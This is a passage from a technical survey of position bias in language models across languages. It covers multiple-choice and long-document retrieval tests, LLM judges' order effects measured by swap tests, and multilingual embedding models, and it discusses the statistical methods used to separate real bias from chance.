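Because each question is asked with its passage at every position, researchers can compare a model's answers question by question. A question scores +1 if the model answers it correctly only when the passage comes first, −1 if only when the passage comes last, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the start-minus-end difference.

Suppose a model gets 10% of 2,000 questions right only when the passage is first and 4% only when it is last. The difference in accuracy is 6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points if researchers compare the two answers to each question. If they treat the two sets of answers as unrelated and accuracy is near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons, including for questions that come in related groups. Researchers who both pair answers and average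 over repeated ones can detect differences several times smaller, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025).

A single statistical model can then combine all the languages and models. For the first and last positions, it could be

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + x · (b + b_model + b_language + b_model,language)

where x is ½ when the relevant passage is first and −½ when it is last. The baseline accounts for the difficulty of each question and for how well each model does in each language. The terms in brackets describe the position bias: its overall average, how it differs between models, how it differs between languages, and the interaction. Using log-odds reduces the distortion near the ceiling.

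The interaction must apply to the effect of position, not just to accuracy. Otherwise the analysis could show that Llama does unusually badly in Hindi but not that its position bias changes there. To test the interaction, researchers can fit the statistical model with and without the interaction term and compare the fits. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used this kind of comparison to study how the difference between people and language models varies among four languages.

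*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one statistical model of this general kind can reproduce the paired test for two language models and extend it to many. General conclusions would still require more language models. Uppadhyay and colleagues used seven and say that more would have improved their estimates of how models differ in sensitivity to tokenization.

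#### Changing the training languages

An interaction between model and language could come from the language's structure or from its share of the training data. Training the same architecture on different proportions of English and Hindi could show which, but even a well-designed test of already trained models could not.

Suppose two copies of a model are trained with the same tokenizer and the same total amount of content, one on 90% English and 10% Hindi and the other on the reverse. If a low share of the training data strengthens the bias, the first copy should be more biased in Hindi and the second in English. If the cause is the structure of Hindi or how the tokenizer splits it, both copies should be more biased in Hindi.

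## Translated test sets: the same questions asked in each language

Parallel test sets let researchers ask the same questions, or nearly the same, in every language. This avoids a weakness of the five-language study by Menschikov and colleagues, which took its English and Russian questions from different datasets than those used for the other three languages. Li and colleagues ran two such tests on eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

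### Position gaps in eight models

The first test was multiple-choice, with the correct option placed at A, B, C and D in turn. Its questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The researchers used 14,042 questions in English. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, they used 25 questions per subject from a translated version, or 1,425 per language. They prompted the models to think step by step before choosing.

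The second test repeated the twenty-document design with questions from MLQA in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The passage containing the answer came 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. Li and colleagues drew 500 questions at random for each language, so the Chinese questions may not be the same as the English ones.

The table gives the position gaps in percentage points, with multiple choice before the slash and documents after it. There was no document test in Japanese.

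| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 / 6.8 | 19.5 / 8.5 | 12.8 / 6.7 | 20.1 / 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 / 3.5 | 12.8 / 4.5 | 10.7 / 2.3 | 6.6 / 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 / 2.3 | 7.0 / 3.0 | 18.5 / 4.3 | 11.5 / 5.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 29.5 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 / 2.3 | 3.1 / 3.8 | 1.3 / 5.5 | 7.0 / 1.2 | 6.9 |
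| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 / 2.1 | 7.6 / 3.8 | 9.0 / 6.3 | 6.7 / 3.2 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 6.2 | 1.6 / 3.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 / 2.1 | 20.8 / 2.7 | 6.0 / 1.2 | 4.1 / 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Average | 3.5 / 3.1 | 9.5 / 4.0 | 11.4 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 4.6 | 10.8 |

On multiple choice, the same model's gap was larger in another language than in English in 30 of 32 cases. In judging tests, *Lost in Translation* (2026) likewise found more position bias outside English in all three families of judge models it compared. On documents, the averages for the four languages are much closer together.

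The size of the gap can depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.2's Chinese gap was 20.8 points on multiple choice but only 2.7 on documents. The model was very sensitive to the order of Chinese answer options, but it could still find answers throughout a long Chinese prompt.

### The gap that chance alone would produce

The English multiple-choice test had about ten times as many questions as the others. This makes the comparison uneven, because chance inflates position gaps more when there are fewer questions.

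The size of this effect depends on how often a model's result changes when the answer moves. Suppose that, between any two positions, the result changes for a share d of the n questions, as often for the better as for the worse. The difference in accuracy between the two positions then has a standard error of √(d/n). Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to this error, because the same questions appear at every position. One can treat each position as having its own independent error of √(d/2n). The expected difference between the highest and the lowest of these errors is

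expected gap = c · √(d/2n)

where c is about 2.06 for four positions and 2.33 for five. Li and colleagues do not report d, so the table gives the expected gap, in points, for three plausible values.

| Test | Questions per position | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, English | 14,042 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Multiple choice, other languages | 1,425 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
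| Documents, every language | 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Pairing the questions makes a big difference. If each position had a fresh sample of 500 questions and accuracy were near 70%, the gap expected by chance in the document test would be 4.8 points, larger than most of the gaps Li and colleagues observed.

On multiple-choice questions, the smaller samples add about a point to the gaps outside English. The average gaps in those languages differ from the English one by 4 to 8 points, so chance explains little of the difference. Li and colleagues also tested a smaller sample of the English questions and report results consistent with the full set.

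For some individual models, though, the correction changes the conclusion. DeepSeek-V4 had an English gap of 1.5 points. With only 1,425 questions, a bias of that size would produce a gap of about 2 points on average, so the model's gaps of 1.6 in Spanish and 2.2 in Chinese aren't evidence of a stronger bias in those languages. GPT-5.2's Spanish gap of 4.1 is also close to what its English bias would produce, but its Chinese gap is far too large to be due to chance.

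In the document test, chance could explain much more. Six of the eight models had English gaps between 2.1 and 2.8 points, about what one would expect from an unbiased model if d is 10%. At that value, an unbiased model's gap would exceed 3.9 points only one time in twenty. Only Qwen3-1.7B exceeds that in English, but six of the eight models do in Arabic.

The Arabic result is weaker than it looks, because a model that reads Arabic less well may also change its answers at random more often. If d were 10% in English and 20% in Arabic, chance would produce average gaps of 2.3 and 3.3 points. That 1-point difference is about two-thirds of the observed difference between the two languages. With d at 20%, the threshold rises to about 5.5 points, and half of the Arabic gaps still reach it. Some of the models therefore probably have a real position bias in Arabic documents, but the evidence that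 it is larger than in English is weak.

Li and colleagues found that most models did better on documents when the answer was near the start or the end. Chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern in most models, so there may be a small lost-in-the-middle effect even where a single model's gap is within the range of chance. On multiple choice, however, accuracy was generally highest when the correct option came first.

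### Why the gaps differ between languages

In the earlier analysis of variance, the interaction between model and language, together with chance, accounted for 53% of the variation in the multiple-choice gaps. Here too, chance explains little, and nearly all of the 53% is real interaction. With 1,425 questions, chance typically moves a gap by about one point, while the model and language averages typically leave about six points of it unexplained.

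The table shows this interaction. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in every other language. Qwen3-30B, from the same family, had its largest gap in Japanese, and GPT-5.2 had its largest in Chinese. Qwen3-235B had a gap of only 1.3 points in Arabic, which suggests that Arabic grammar or script does not cause a large bias by itself.

A large gap on one task also doesn't imply a large gap on the other for the same model and language. Across the 24 non-English combinations of model and language that appear in both tests, the correlation between the two gaps is 0.36. Without Qwen3-1.7B, which did badly on both, it falls to 0.06. Random variation in the document gaps lowers this correlation, but a strong shared cause should still be visible. The multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to how a model will use long prompts in the same language.

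Lower accuracy can also widen a gap. Suppose GPT-5.2 answered about 90% of the English questions correctly. A gap of 3.6 points at that accuracy would be the same shift in log-odds as a gap of about 6.5 points near 80% accuracy, or 10 points near 50%. The gaps of 6.0 points in Arabic and Japanese could therefore reflect lower accuracy rather than greater sensitivity to position. The Chinese gap is too large for this explanation, because the same shift never produces a gap of more than about 10 points.

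The amount of Chinese in the training data is another possible cause. Seven of the eight models come from Chinese companies, which probably train on more Chinese text than OpenAI, the developer of the eighth, GPT-5.2. If a language's low share of the training data strengthens the bias, the seven should show relatively little bias in Chinese. Their average multiple-choice gap was 7.8 points in Chinese and 11.5 in Japanese, while GPT-5.2 had a much larger gap in Chinese than in Japanese. This fits the hypothesis, but the seven models had almost the same average gap in Spanish (8.1) as in Chinese, and GPT-5.2 is the only model to compare them with. The document test doesn't support the hypothesis, since GPT-5.2 had one of the smallest Chinese gaps there.

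The prompt format may matter as much as any of these. In English, GPT-5.2's gap ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points across four formats, and with 14,042 questions chance cannot explain that range. Li and colleagues used only one format in the other languages, so the Chinese result could be specific to that format. They also scored answers by exact match on the option letter. If a model failed to give its letter in the expected form more often for some positions than for others, those failures would look like position bias.

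### Model size and reasoning

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias weakens as models grow. On documents, the clearest drop is between the smallest model and the rest. Qwen3-1.7B had an average gap of 8.0 points across the four languages, compared with 4.1 for Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4 has about 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but its average gap was also 4.1. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average, 2.2, which is no more than an unbiased model might show.

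On multiple-choice questions outside English, the average gap did not shrink steadily with model size. It fell from 18.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 9.2 for Qwen3-8B, then rose to 16.1 for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (about 3 billion) for each token, so it may behave more like a small model than its total size suggests. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest average gap, 2.6 points, but GPT-5.2 had the same gap as Qwen3-8B, 9.2. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

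GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are the newest models in this comparison, and later models may behave differently.

Reasoning has a clearer effect, at least in English. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, the eight models had an average multiple-choice gap of 8.0 points. Adding an instruction to think step by step reduced it to 3.5. For Qwen3-235B, the gap fell from 12.1 to 2.7, but GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

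Adding solved examples to the prompt sometimes made the bias worse. Five examples without reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points and Qwen3-30B's from 8.6 to 19.8. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly spread over the four letters, which could teach the model to favour some letters. This bias would come from the prompt, although some models were much more susceptible to it than others. Examples with reasoning reduced the average gap to 2.9 points but raised GPT-5.2's to 8.1.

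All the multiple-choice tests outside English used step-by-step prompts, so they do not show whether reasoning helps as much in other languages. A short instruction to reason was not enough to remove large gaps such as GPT-5.2's in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also compared the ordinary and thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking mode, which produces long written reasoning, made accuracy more even across positions on documents and reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's multiple-choice gaps. DeepSeek-V4 had little multiple-choice bias in ordinary mode, and its accuracy on that test was lower in thinking mode. The researchers suspect that the model overthinks simple questions.

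To see why thinking helps with documents, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode. In 25 of them, the ordinary mode had failed to resolve a conflict between passages, and in 18 it had not cited the most relevant passage. The other 22 had no clear explanation. This suggests that a model can recover from a poor first selection of passages by comparing them as it reasons. The reasoning also repeats relevant information near the end of the context, which may make its original position less important. Thinking mode takes longer and uses more computation for every answer.

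### Varying the language and position of the answer separately

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the whole prompt changes language. An earlier study, *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024), varied the language of the answering passage separately from that of the distractors. It used MLQA questions, always in English, with answering passages in English, German, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic. The answering passage came at the start, middle or end of the distractors, in prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

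They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy was highest when the answer was at the start or end of the prompt, so the lost-in-the-middle pattern extended beyond English-only prompts. The language of the passage containing the answer also had a very large effect. The next table gives the accuracy of two of the models, in percent, averaged over prompt lengths.

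| Answering passage | Distractors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 68 | 61 |
| English | Hindi | 80 | 70 |
| Hindi | English | 25 | 23 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 32 | 29 |

Changing the answering passage from English to Hindi lowered Mistral's accuracy by 43 points when the distractors were in English. Changing the distractors to Hindi raised it by 12 points when the answering passage was in English, perhaps because the English passage stood out or because Hindi distractors misled the model less. But Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, found the English passage less often among Hindi distractors (61%) than among English ones (70%).

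The drop for Hindi reflects the test's design as well as how well the models read Hindi. The models had to match an English question to a Hindi passage, and the researchers translated answers into English with Google Translate before scoring them. A correct name could be marked wrong if the translation spelled it differently.

Hengle and colleagues suggest that position bias may combine with a model's weaker ability in some languages, making information in the middle especially hard to use in those languages. A comparison across languages needs to measure this interaction, but they leave it for future work.

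Two features of the design would also make it harder to measure. The distractors appeared in order of relevance, so an answering passage at the start was next to the most relevant distractors and one at the end was next to the least relevant. The answering passages were also not exact translations of each other. One question was which company John Welch Jr. ran from 1981. Both versions of the passage name General Electric, but only the English one adds that the company's value rose 4,000% during his tenure. Small differences like this affect MLQA tests generally, including the document test of Li and colleagues.

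#### Mistral's positional encoding and tuning

Mistral 7B uses RoPE, although Hengle and colleagues write that it uses ALiBi, so their Mistral results are not evidence about how ALiBi behaves across languages. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists a RoPE setting of one million, which makes the slowest coordinates rotate about a hundred times more slowly than the common setting of 10,000.

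The model card also undermines Hengle and colleagues' comparison of Mistral before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model was right 47% of the time on average and the base model 17%. Adding distractors lowered the base model's score from 38% to 10% at worst, and the tuned model's from 59% to 40%. Hengle and colleagues credit the tuning for the difference, but their base model was version 0.1, while Mistral AI made the tuned model from version 0.2. Version 0.1 has a context window of 8,000 tokens and version 0.2 has one of 32,000, so the prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens exceeded the base model's intended range. Mistral AI also removed the sliding-window mask and changed the RoPE setting in version 0.2.

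At 4,000 tokens, both models were within range, and the tuned one still scored much higher, at 48% against 14%. Tuning probably helped there, because a base model has had little practice answering questions on request. But these averages combine all positions, so they do not show whether tuning changed the position bias.

### Long reports in six languages

*MGAL* has closer translations than MLQA. Its texts are United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Every version of a report has the same numbered paragraphs and the same number of sentences in each paragraph, so a fact appears in the same place in all six languages. The benchmark has 420 items per task in each language, divided among the beginning, middle and end of the reports.

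On questions about a single paragraph, the twelve models averaged 74.9% accuracy when the paragraph was near the beginning, 72.5% in the middle and 73.5% at the end. Nine of the twelve did worst in the middle. The models needed the reports to answer. Without them, average accuracy fell from 73% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The dip in the middle is small and may come from the questions. Liu and colleagues moved the same paragraph through the prompt, but *MGAL* has different questions for each position. With about 140 questions per position, the standard error at 73% accuracy is nearly 4 points. Testing the same questions in six languages reduces this error only to the extent that a model's mistakes differ between languages. The nine models with the same dip aren't nine separate confirmations either, because they all answered the same questions.

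The pattern changed when a question required two paragraphs. Average accuracy was 73% with both paragraphs in the middle, 71% with both near the beginning and 68% with both near the end. The middle had the highest accuracy of the three, whereas the lost-in-the-middle effect would give it the lowest. Again, the questions with both paragraphs in the middle may have been easier.

When the models in *MGAL* had to restore missing sentences from a list of candidates, eight of the twelve did best near the beginning of the document, averaged over positions within the paragraph. Kimi-K2, for example, restored 16% of the sentences there, 11% in the middle and 8% at the end. Only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 did best in the middle. GPT-5 restored 26% near the beginning, 34% in the middle and 31% at the end. These scores do not support the paper's statement that most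 models did best in the middle, and the explanation that shallow cues help there can apply to a minority of the models at most.

One experiment in *MGAL* does keep the items the same. The researchers moved the instructions and candidate sentences, which normally come after the report, to the beginning or middle. Accuracy rose for nearby blanks and fell for distant ones, so a model's apparent preference for a position can partly be a preference for text close to the instructions. This effect should favour the end of the report in the usual layout, yet eight models did best near the beginning. Some other influence must have outweighed it, possibly the models' preference for early text or easier sentences at the start of the reports.

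The order of the candidates also affected accuracy, which was 24% when the most confusing wrong sentences came last in the list and 16% when they came first.

All these results pool the six languages. Reporting the scores separately for each language would be informative because the translations are so closely aligned. The questions at each position should be similarly difficult in every language, so a much deeper dip in Arabic than in English would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions.

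### Hidden sentences in 26 languages

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of languages, but with a simpler task. The researchers hid sentences in books, each pairing a word with a "magic number", and asked models to find the number. Native speakers translated the instructions from English into 25 other languages. The position of the hidden sentence varied between prompts, but the published results average over all positions.

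Kim and colleagues found that language matters more in longer prompts. On the version of the test with one hidden sentence, the accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000. They suggest this is because developers use little text in the smaller languages when training models to handle long prompts.

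Position bias could contribute to this pattern. A sentence in the middle of a longer prompt is further from both ends, and if this lowers accuracy mainly in the smaller languages, the difference between languages would grow with length. A general weakness with long texts in those languages would have the same effect, and scores averaged over positions cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The amount of training text does not explain the whole ranking. Across the retrieval tasks at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the models averaged 88% in Polish, 84% in English and 62% in Chinese. Chinese ranked fourth from last, although it is a major language in the Qwen models' training data.

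The surrounding text may account for some of these differences, because each language had a different book. In one Chinese prompt, o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to find the magic number for the word "book". The surrounding text, a collection by Lu Xun, includes a passage where someone sees the two Chinese characters for "eat people" all over a history book. The model wrongly answered "2". No other language had this passage, so the error is weak evidence about the effect of Chinese itself.

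The language of the instructions also had a large effect. With a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, average accuracy rose from 61% to 78% when Kim and colleagues gave the instructions in English instead of Korean. With an English book of 64,000 tokens, Korean instructions lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%. A fully translated prompt therefore combines the difficulty of reading a long text in a language with the difficulty of following instructions in that language. Position tests could separate the two by varying the language of the text and the language of the instructions independently, as Kim and colleagues did for three languages.

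Sorting the existing results by position would give only a rough answer. Each combination of task, language and length has 50 prompts, so dividing them into beginning, middle and end leaves about 17 in each group. With that few prompts, the standard error is around 10 points when accuracy is 80%. Researchers would have to combine results from several languages or tasks to detect position gaps of the size Li and colleagues found on documents.

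## Models that judge or index text in several languages

Position can also matter in tasks other than finding an answer in a passage. Developers use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and embedding models to turn a whole document into one vector for search. Several 2026 studies tested such models in more than one language.

### The swap test

In the swap test, which shows a judge each pair in both orders, a pair with a known better answer has four possible outcomes. The judge picks the better answer both times, the worse answer both times, whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Let F be the share of pairs in which it picks the first answer both times, and S the share in which it picks the second both times. Then

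flip rate = F + S

start-minus-end difference = F − S

The start-minus-end difference is the judge's accuracy with the better answer first minus its accuracy with the better answer second. A judge with F = 20% and S = 10% has a flip rate of 30% and a difference of +10 points. If F and S are both 15%, the flip rate is still 30% but the difference is zero. The flip rate therefore measures how often order decides the verdict, while the difference shows whether the judge favours one position overall.

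In *FiRE* (2026), judges compared pairs of English-to-Chinese translations for faithfulness, fluency and style, and more than 30% of their verdicts changed with the order of the translations. The measured flip rate depends on how researchers treat ties. A judge that is allowed to answer "Equal" can pick one answer in the first order and call a tie in the other. Zarei and colleagues count this separately from a full reversal.

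### Answers about images in 25 languages

*Lost in Translation* gave each judge an image, a question about it and two candidate answers. The researchers started from English pairs with a known better answer. They used Gemini-3-Pro to translate each question and both answers into 24 other languages and left the images unchanged, which gave about 1,240 pairs per language. They checked low-scoring items by translating them back into English, and redid or removed the bad ones. A native speaker rated 73% of 300 Bengali items perfect and the rest good.

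The paper measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original and the reversed order, regardless of which order gave the higher accuracy. The table gives the average bias in percentage points and the average accuracy in percent for three families of open models. The accuracies are averages of the paper's figures for individual models.

| Family | Bias, English | Bias, other languages | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other languages |
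|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (5 models) | 11.0 | 14.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| InternVL-3.5 (5 models) | 15.8 | 31.2 | 56.9 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3 (3 models) | 5.1 | 10.0 | 43.4 | 40.5 |

Position bias was about twice as large outside English in InternVL-3.5 and Gemma-3, and it grew less in Qwen3-VL. If 30% of a judge's verdicts flip, the difference in one language varies by about 1.6 points by chance, far less than the increase for InternVL-3.5. The measure gives the size of the bias but not its direction, so it cannot show whether a model favours the first answer in one language and the second in another.

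The measured bias is also hard to compare between tests, because it depends on how often the better answer comes first. If that happens in a share q of the original pairs, reversing every pair changes accuracy by (2q − 1)(F − S), where F and S are the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first and second. A judge with a strong preference for one position would therefore show no bias if q were one half. The paper does not give q. The comparison between languages still holds, because every language has the same pairs. But the same models had biases of only 1 to 6 points on a second test, about charts, and a more even mix of orders could explain some of that drop.

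Bias varied much more between models than between languages. Average bias among the 15 open models ranged from 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. The paper also gives the variance of each model's bias across languages. From these figures one can calculate that differences between the models' averages make up about 87% of the total variation. The other 13% comes from language, its interaction with the model, and chance. Without InternVL-3.5-2B, the models' share is 81%. Like the earlier variance shares, these describe only the tested models.

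### English, Chinese and a mixture of the two

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test in which one answer in each pair objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated every pair into Chinese and rewrote it in a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve every error in the answers. Four judges compared the answers in each version in both orders and could declare a tie.

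The next table gives the flip rate in percent before the slash and the start-minus-end difference in points after it. Yin reports the flip rates, which also count cases where a judge declares a tie in only one order. The differences are calculated from how often each judge chose the answer shown first.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6 / +5.7 | 15.3 / +6.7 | 18.4 / −0.1 |
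| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.3 / +5.5 | 11.5 / +8.7 | 12.7 / +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3 / +9.2 | 16.0 / +14.6 | 22.2 / +19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.0 / +9.1 | 16.7 / +7.3 | 19.1 / +3.7 |
| Average | 12.1 / +7.4 | 14.9 / +9.3 | 18.1 / +7.4 |

All four judges flipped more often in Chinese than in English, and most often in the mixed version, but their preference for the first answer did not always grow with the flip rate. Gemini's preference roughly doubled, and nearly all its flips favored the first answer in every version. Claude's flip rate was highest in the mixed version, yet its preference disappeared there because it picked the second answer in both orders about as often as it picked the first in both. On average, mixing the languages raised the flip rate by half and left the preference for the first answer unchanged.

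Most of these figures have a standard error of about two points, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but Gemini's change from English to the mixture is too large for that. Changing the language did not clearly reverse any judge's preference, but its effect depended on the judge. The same change strengthened one judge's preference for the first answer and probably weakened another's.

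### A small judge in four languages

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. KC used a program to damage copies of ten good answers per language. The program cut sentences, shuffled them, changed numbers, deleted names or added repetitions, each at two levels of severity. This gave 100 pairs of original and damaged answers per language. The original should be the better answer in each pair, so KC did not ask people to judge them.

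KC reports accuracy, consistency and the start-minus-end difference. Assuming that the judge called no ties, which fits all the figures, one can recover how many of the 100 pairs had each outcome:

| Language | Better both times | First both times | Second both times | Worse both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63 | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Hindi | 67 | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| Arabic | 59 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
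| Swahili | 40 | 22 | 30 | 8 |

The evidence that the direction of the judge's bias changes with language is very weak. The judge seems to favour the first answer in English and Hindi (+7 and +9 points) and the second in Arabic and Swahili (−4 and −8 points), but the standard errors would be 6 to 7 points even if all 100 pairs were independent, and the pairs come from only ten original answers. There is somewhat better evidence that the flip rate is higher in Swahili (52%) than in English (37%).

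The damage may also differ between languages. To delete names, the program looks for capitalised words and similar cues, but the scripts used for Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. If the program found little to delete, the two answers would be almost identical, with little except their order to distinguish them. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so a lack of capital letters cannot explain its higher flip rate.

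### Preferring a language is a different bias

When the two answers are in different languages, a judge may prefer one because of its language. The swap test can separate this preference from position bias, because each language then comes first equally often.

Yin had four judges compare the better English answer with its Chinese translation, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose a version, all four chose the Chinese one more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English one in 2.6%.

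In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages, and did not allow ties. Most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was in English, at least when the question was also in English. The researchers averaged over both answer orders, except for GPT-5.1, which they ran in only one order to save money. The other study found the opposite preference, but it compared equally good answers.

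Judge models could prefer English answers because English is more familiar to them. Zhou and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can predict a text well. The judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. For one multilingual judge, M-Prometheus-14B, perplexity and the language of the answers together predicted its choices better than perplexity alone, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

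Verdicts can also change with language when a model sees only one answer, so there is no order to swap. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models grade answers one at a time, on tasks with the same content in several languages. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This measure understates agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7% of the answers on one task but scored only 0.14. Still, the grades varied with language, so a changed verdict in another language is not by itself a sign of position bias.

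### Could uncertainty explain the larger order effects?

A judge model that processes Hindi or Swahili less well will have low confidence on more pairs of answers, and in those cases it may choose based on the order of the answers. Language would then affect position bias only by making the task harder.

A simple model shows how much lower skill could do. Suppose a judge has no preference for either place and is right with probability p each time it sees a pair, independently in the two orders. It flips whenever it is right once and wrong once, so

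expected flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

KC's judge was 81.5% accurate in English and 66.0% accurate in Swahili. From accuracy alone, the expected flip rates are 30% and 45%, and the observed rates were 37% and 52%. Lower accuracy could therefore account for the whole 15-point rise, although real pairs differ in difficulty and the judge's two verdicts may not be independent.

Comparisons between judges seem to support this explanation, but less strongly than they first appear to. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar and found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. The weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that flips on a pair must be wrong in one of the two orders, which lowers its accuracy.

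The start-minus-end difference avoids much of this problem because flips in opposite directions cancel. Among the 15 open models in *Lost in Translation*, the correlation between average accuracy and average position bias is only −0.14. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B were almost equally accurate, at 61.9% and 62.2%, but their biases were 36.4 and 2.5 points. Order can decide the verdict more often when a judge is less skilled, but whether the judge then favours one position depends on something else about the model.

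The same paper allows a rough test across languages. Gemma-3 and InternVL-3.5, whose bias doubled outside English, lost about 3 points of accuracy there, while Qwen3-VL lost about 1 point and its bias grew by less than a third. This fits the uncertainty explanation, though three families are very few. The explanation accounts less well for the size of the increase. If a judge used to get a pair right in both orders and now always picks the first answer, its average accuracy on that pair falls from 100% to 50%, and its start-minus-end difference rises from 0 to 100 points. A 3-point loss of accuracy should therefore add about 6 points of bias, which is close to Gemma-3's increase of 5 points but far below InternVL-3.5's increase of 15.

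Uncertainty could still explain the larger rise, because accuracy is a poor guide to how unsure a judge is. A judge may also start choosing by order on pairs that it used to get wrong both times, which raises its accuracy. InternVL-3.5 had many such pairs, since it was right only a little more than half the time.

Yin's results show the same problem. The four judges averaged 84.0% accuracy in English, 79.7% in Chinese and 79.8% in mixed text, with ties counted as half right. Chinese and mixed text were about equally hard by this measure, but the flip rate rose by 2.8 points in Chinese and 6.0 in mixed text. Either mixing languages makes judges less certain without making them less accurate, or it increases the effect of order in some other way. *FiRE* likewise concludes that difficulty and position bias are partly separate problems, because order effects do not fully explain why judges disagree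 with people on hard translations.

Reasoning before the verdict seems to make judges more consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges in thinking mode were more consistent when the order changed, and the reasoning models in *FiRE* were generally among the more consistent ones. Reasoning may have this effect because it reduces uncertainty, but these comparisons do not rule out other effects.

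A better test would use the probability that a judge assigns to each answer. Researchers could average each answer's probability over the two orders to estimate the judge's uncertainty about a pair, then compare English and Hindi pairs with the same estimate. If the order effects were still larger in Hindi, uncertainty alone could not explain the difference.

### Long documents as single vectors

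If a document's vector mostly reflects its opening, a search for something near the end may miss the document. *PosIR* found position bias in most of the embedding models it tested, both in multilingual searches and in searches where the query and document were in different languages. The bias grew with document length. Most models favoured the start, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end.

Schuhmacher and colleagues varied both position and language. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles, each 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, into one document and made a version for every possible order. They measured the cosine similarity between the document's vector and the vector of each article on its own, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Without position bias, an article would be equally similar to the document wherever it appeared.

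Of the two encoders tested, mGTE takes the document's vector from a special token at the start, and jina-v3 averages the vectors of all the tokens. For documents made of three articles in one language, the table gives the similarity of the first article minus that of the last. The last row shows mGTE after the correction that equalises attention between blocks of text.

| Model | English | Chinese | German | Italian | Korean | Hindi |
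|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| jina-v3 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| mGTE, corrected | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

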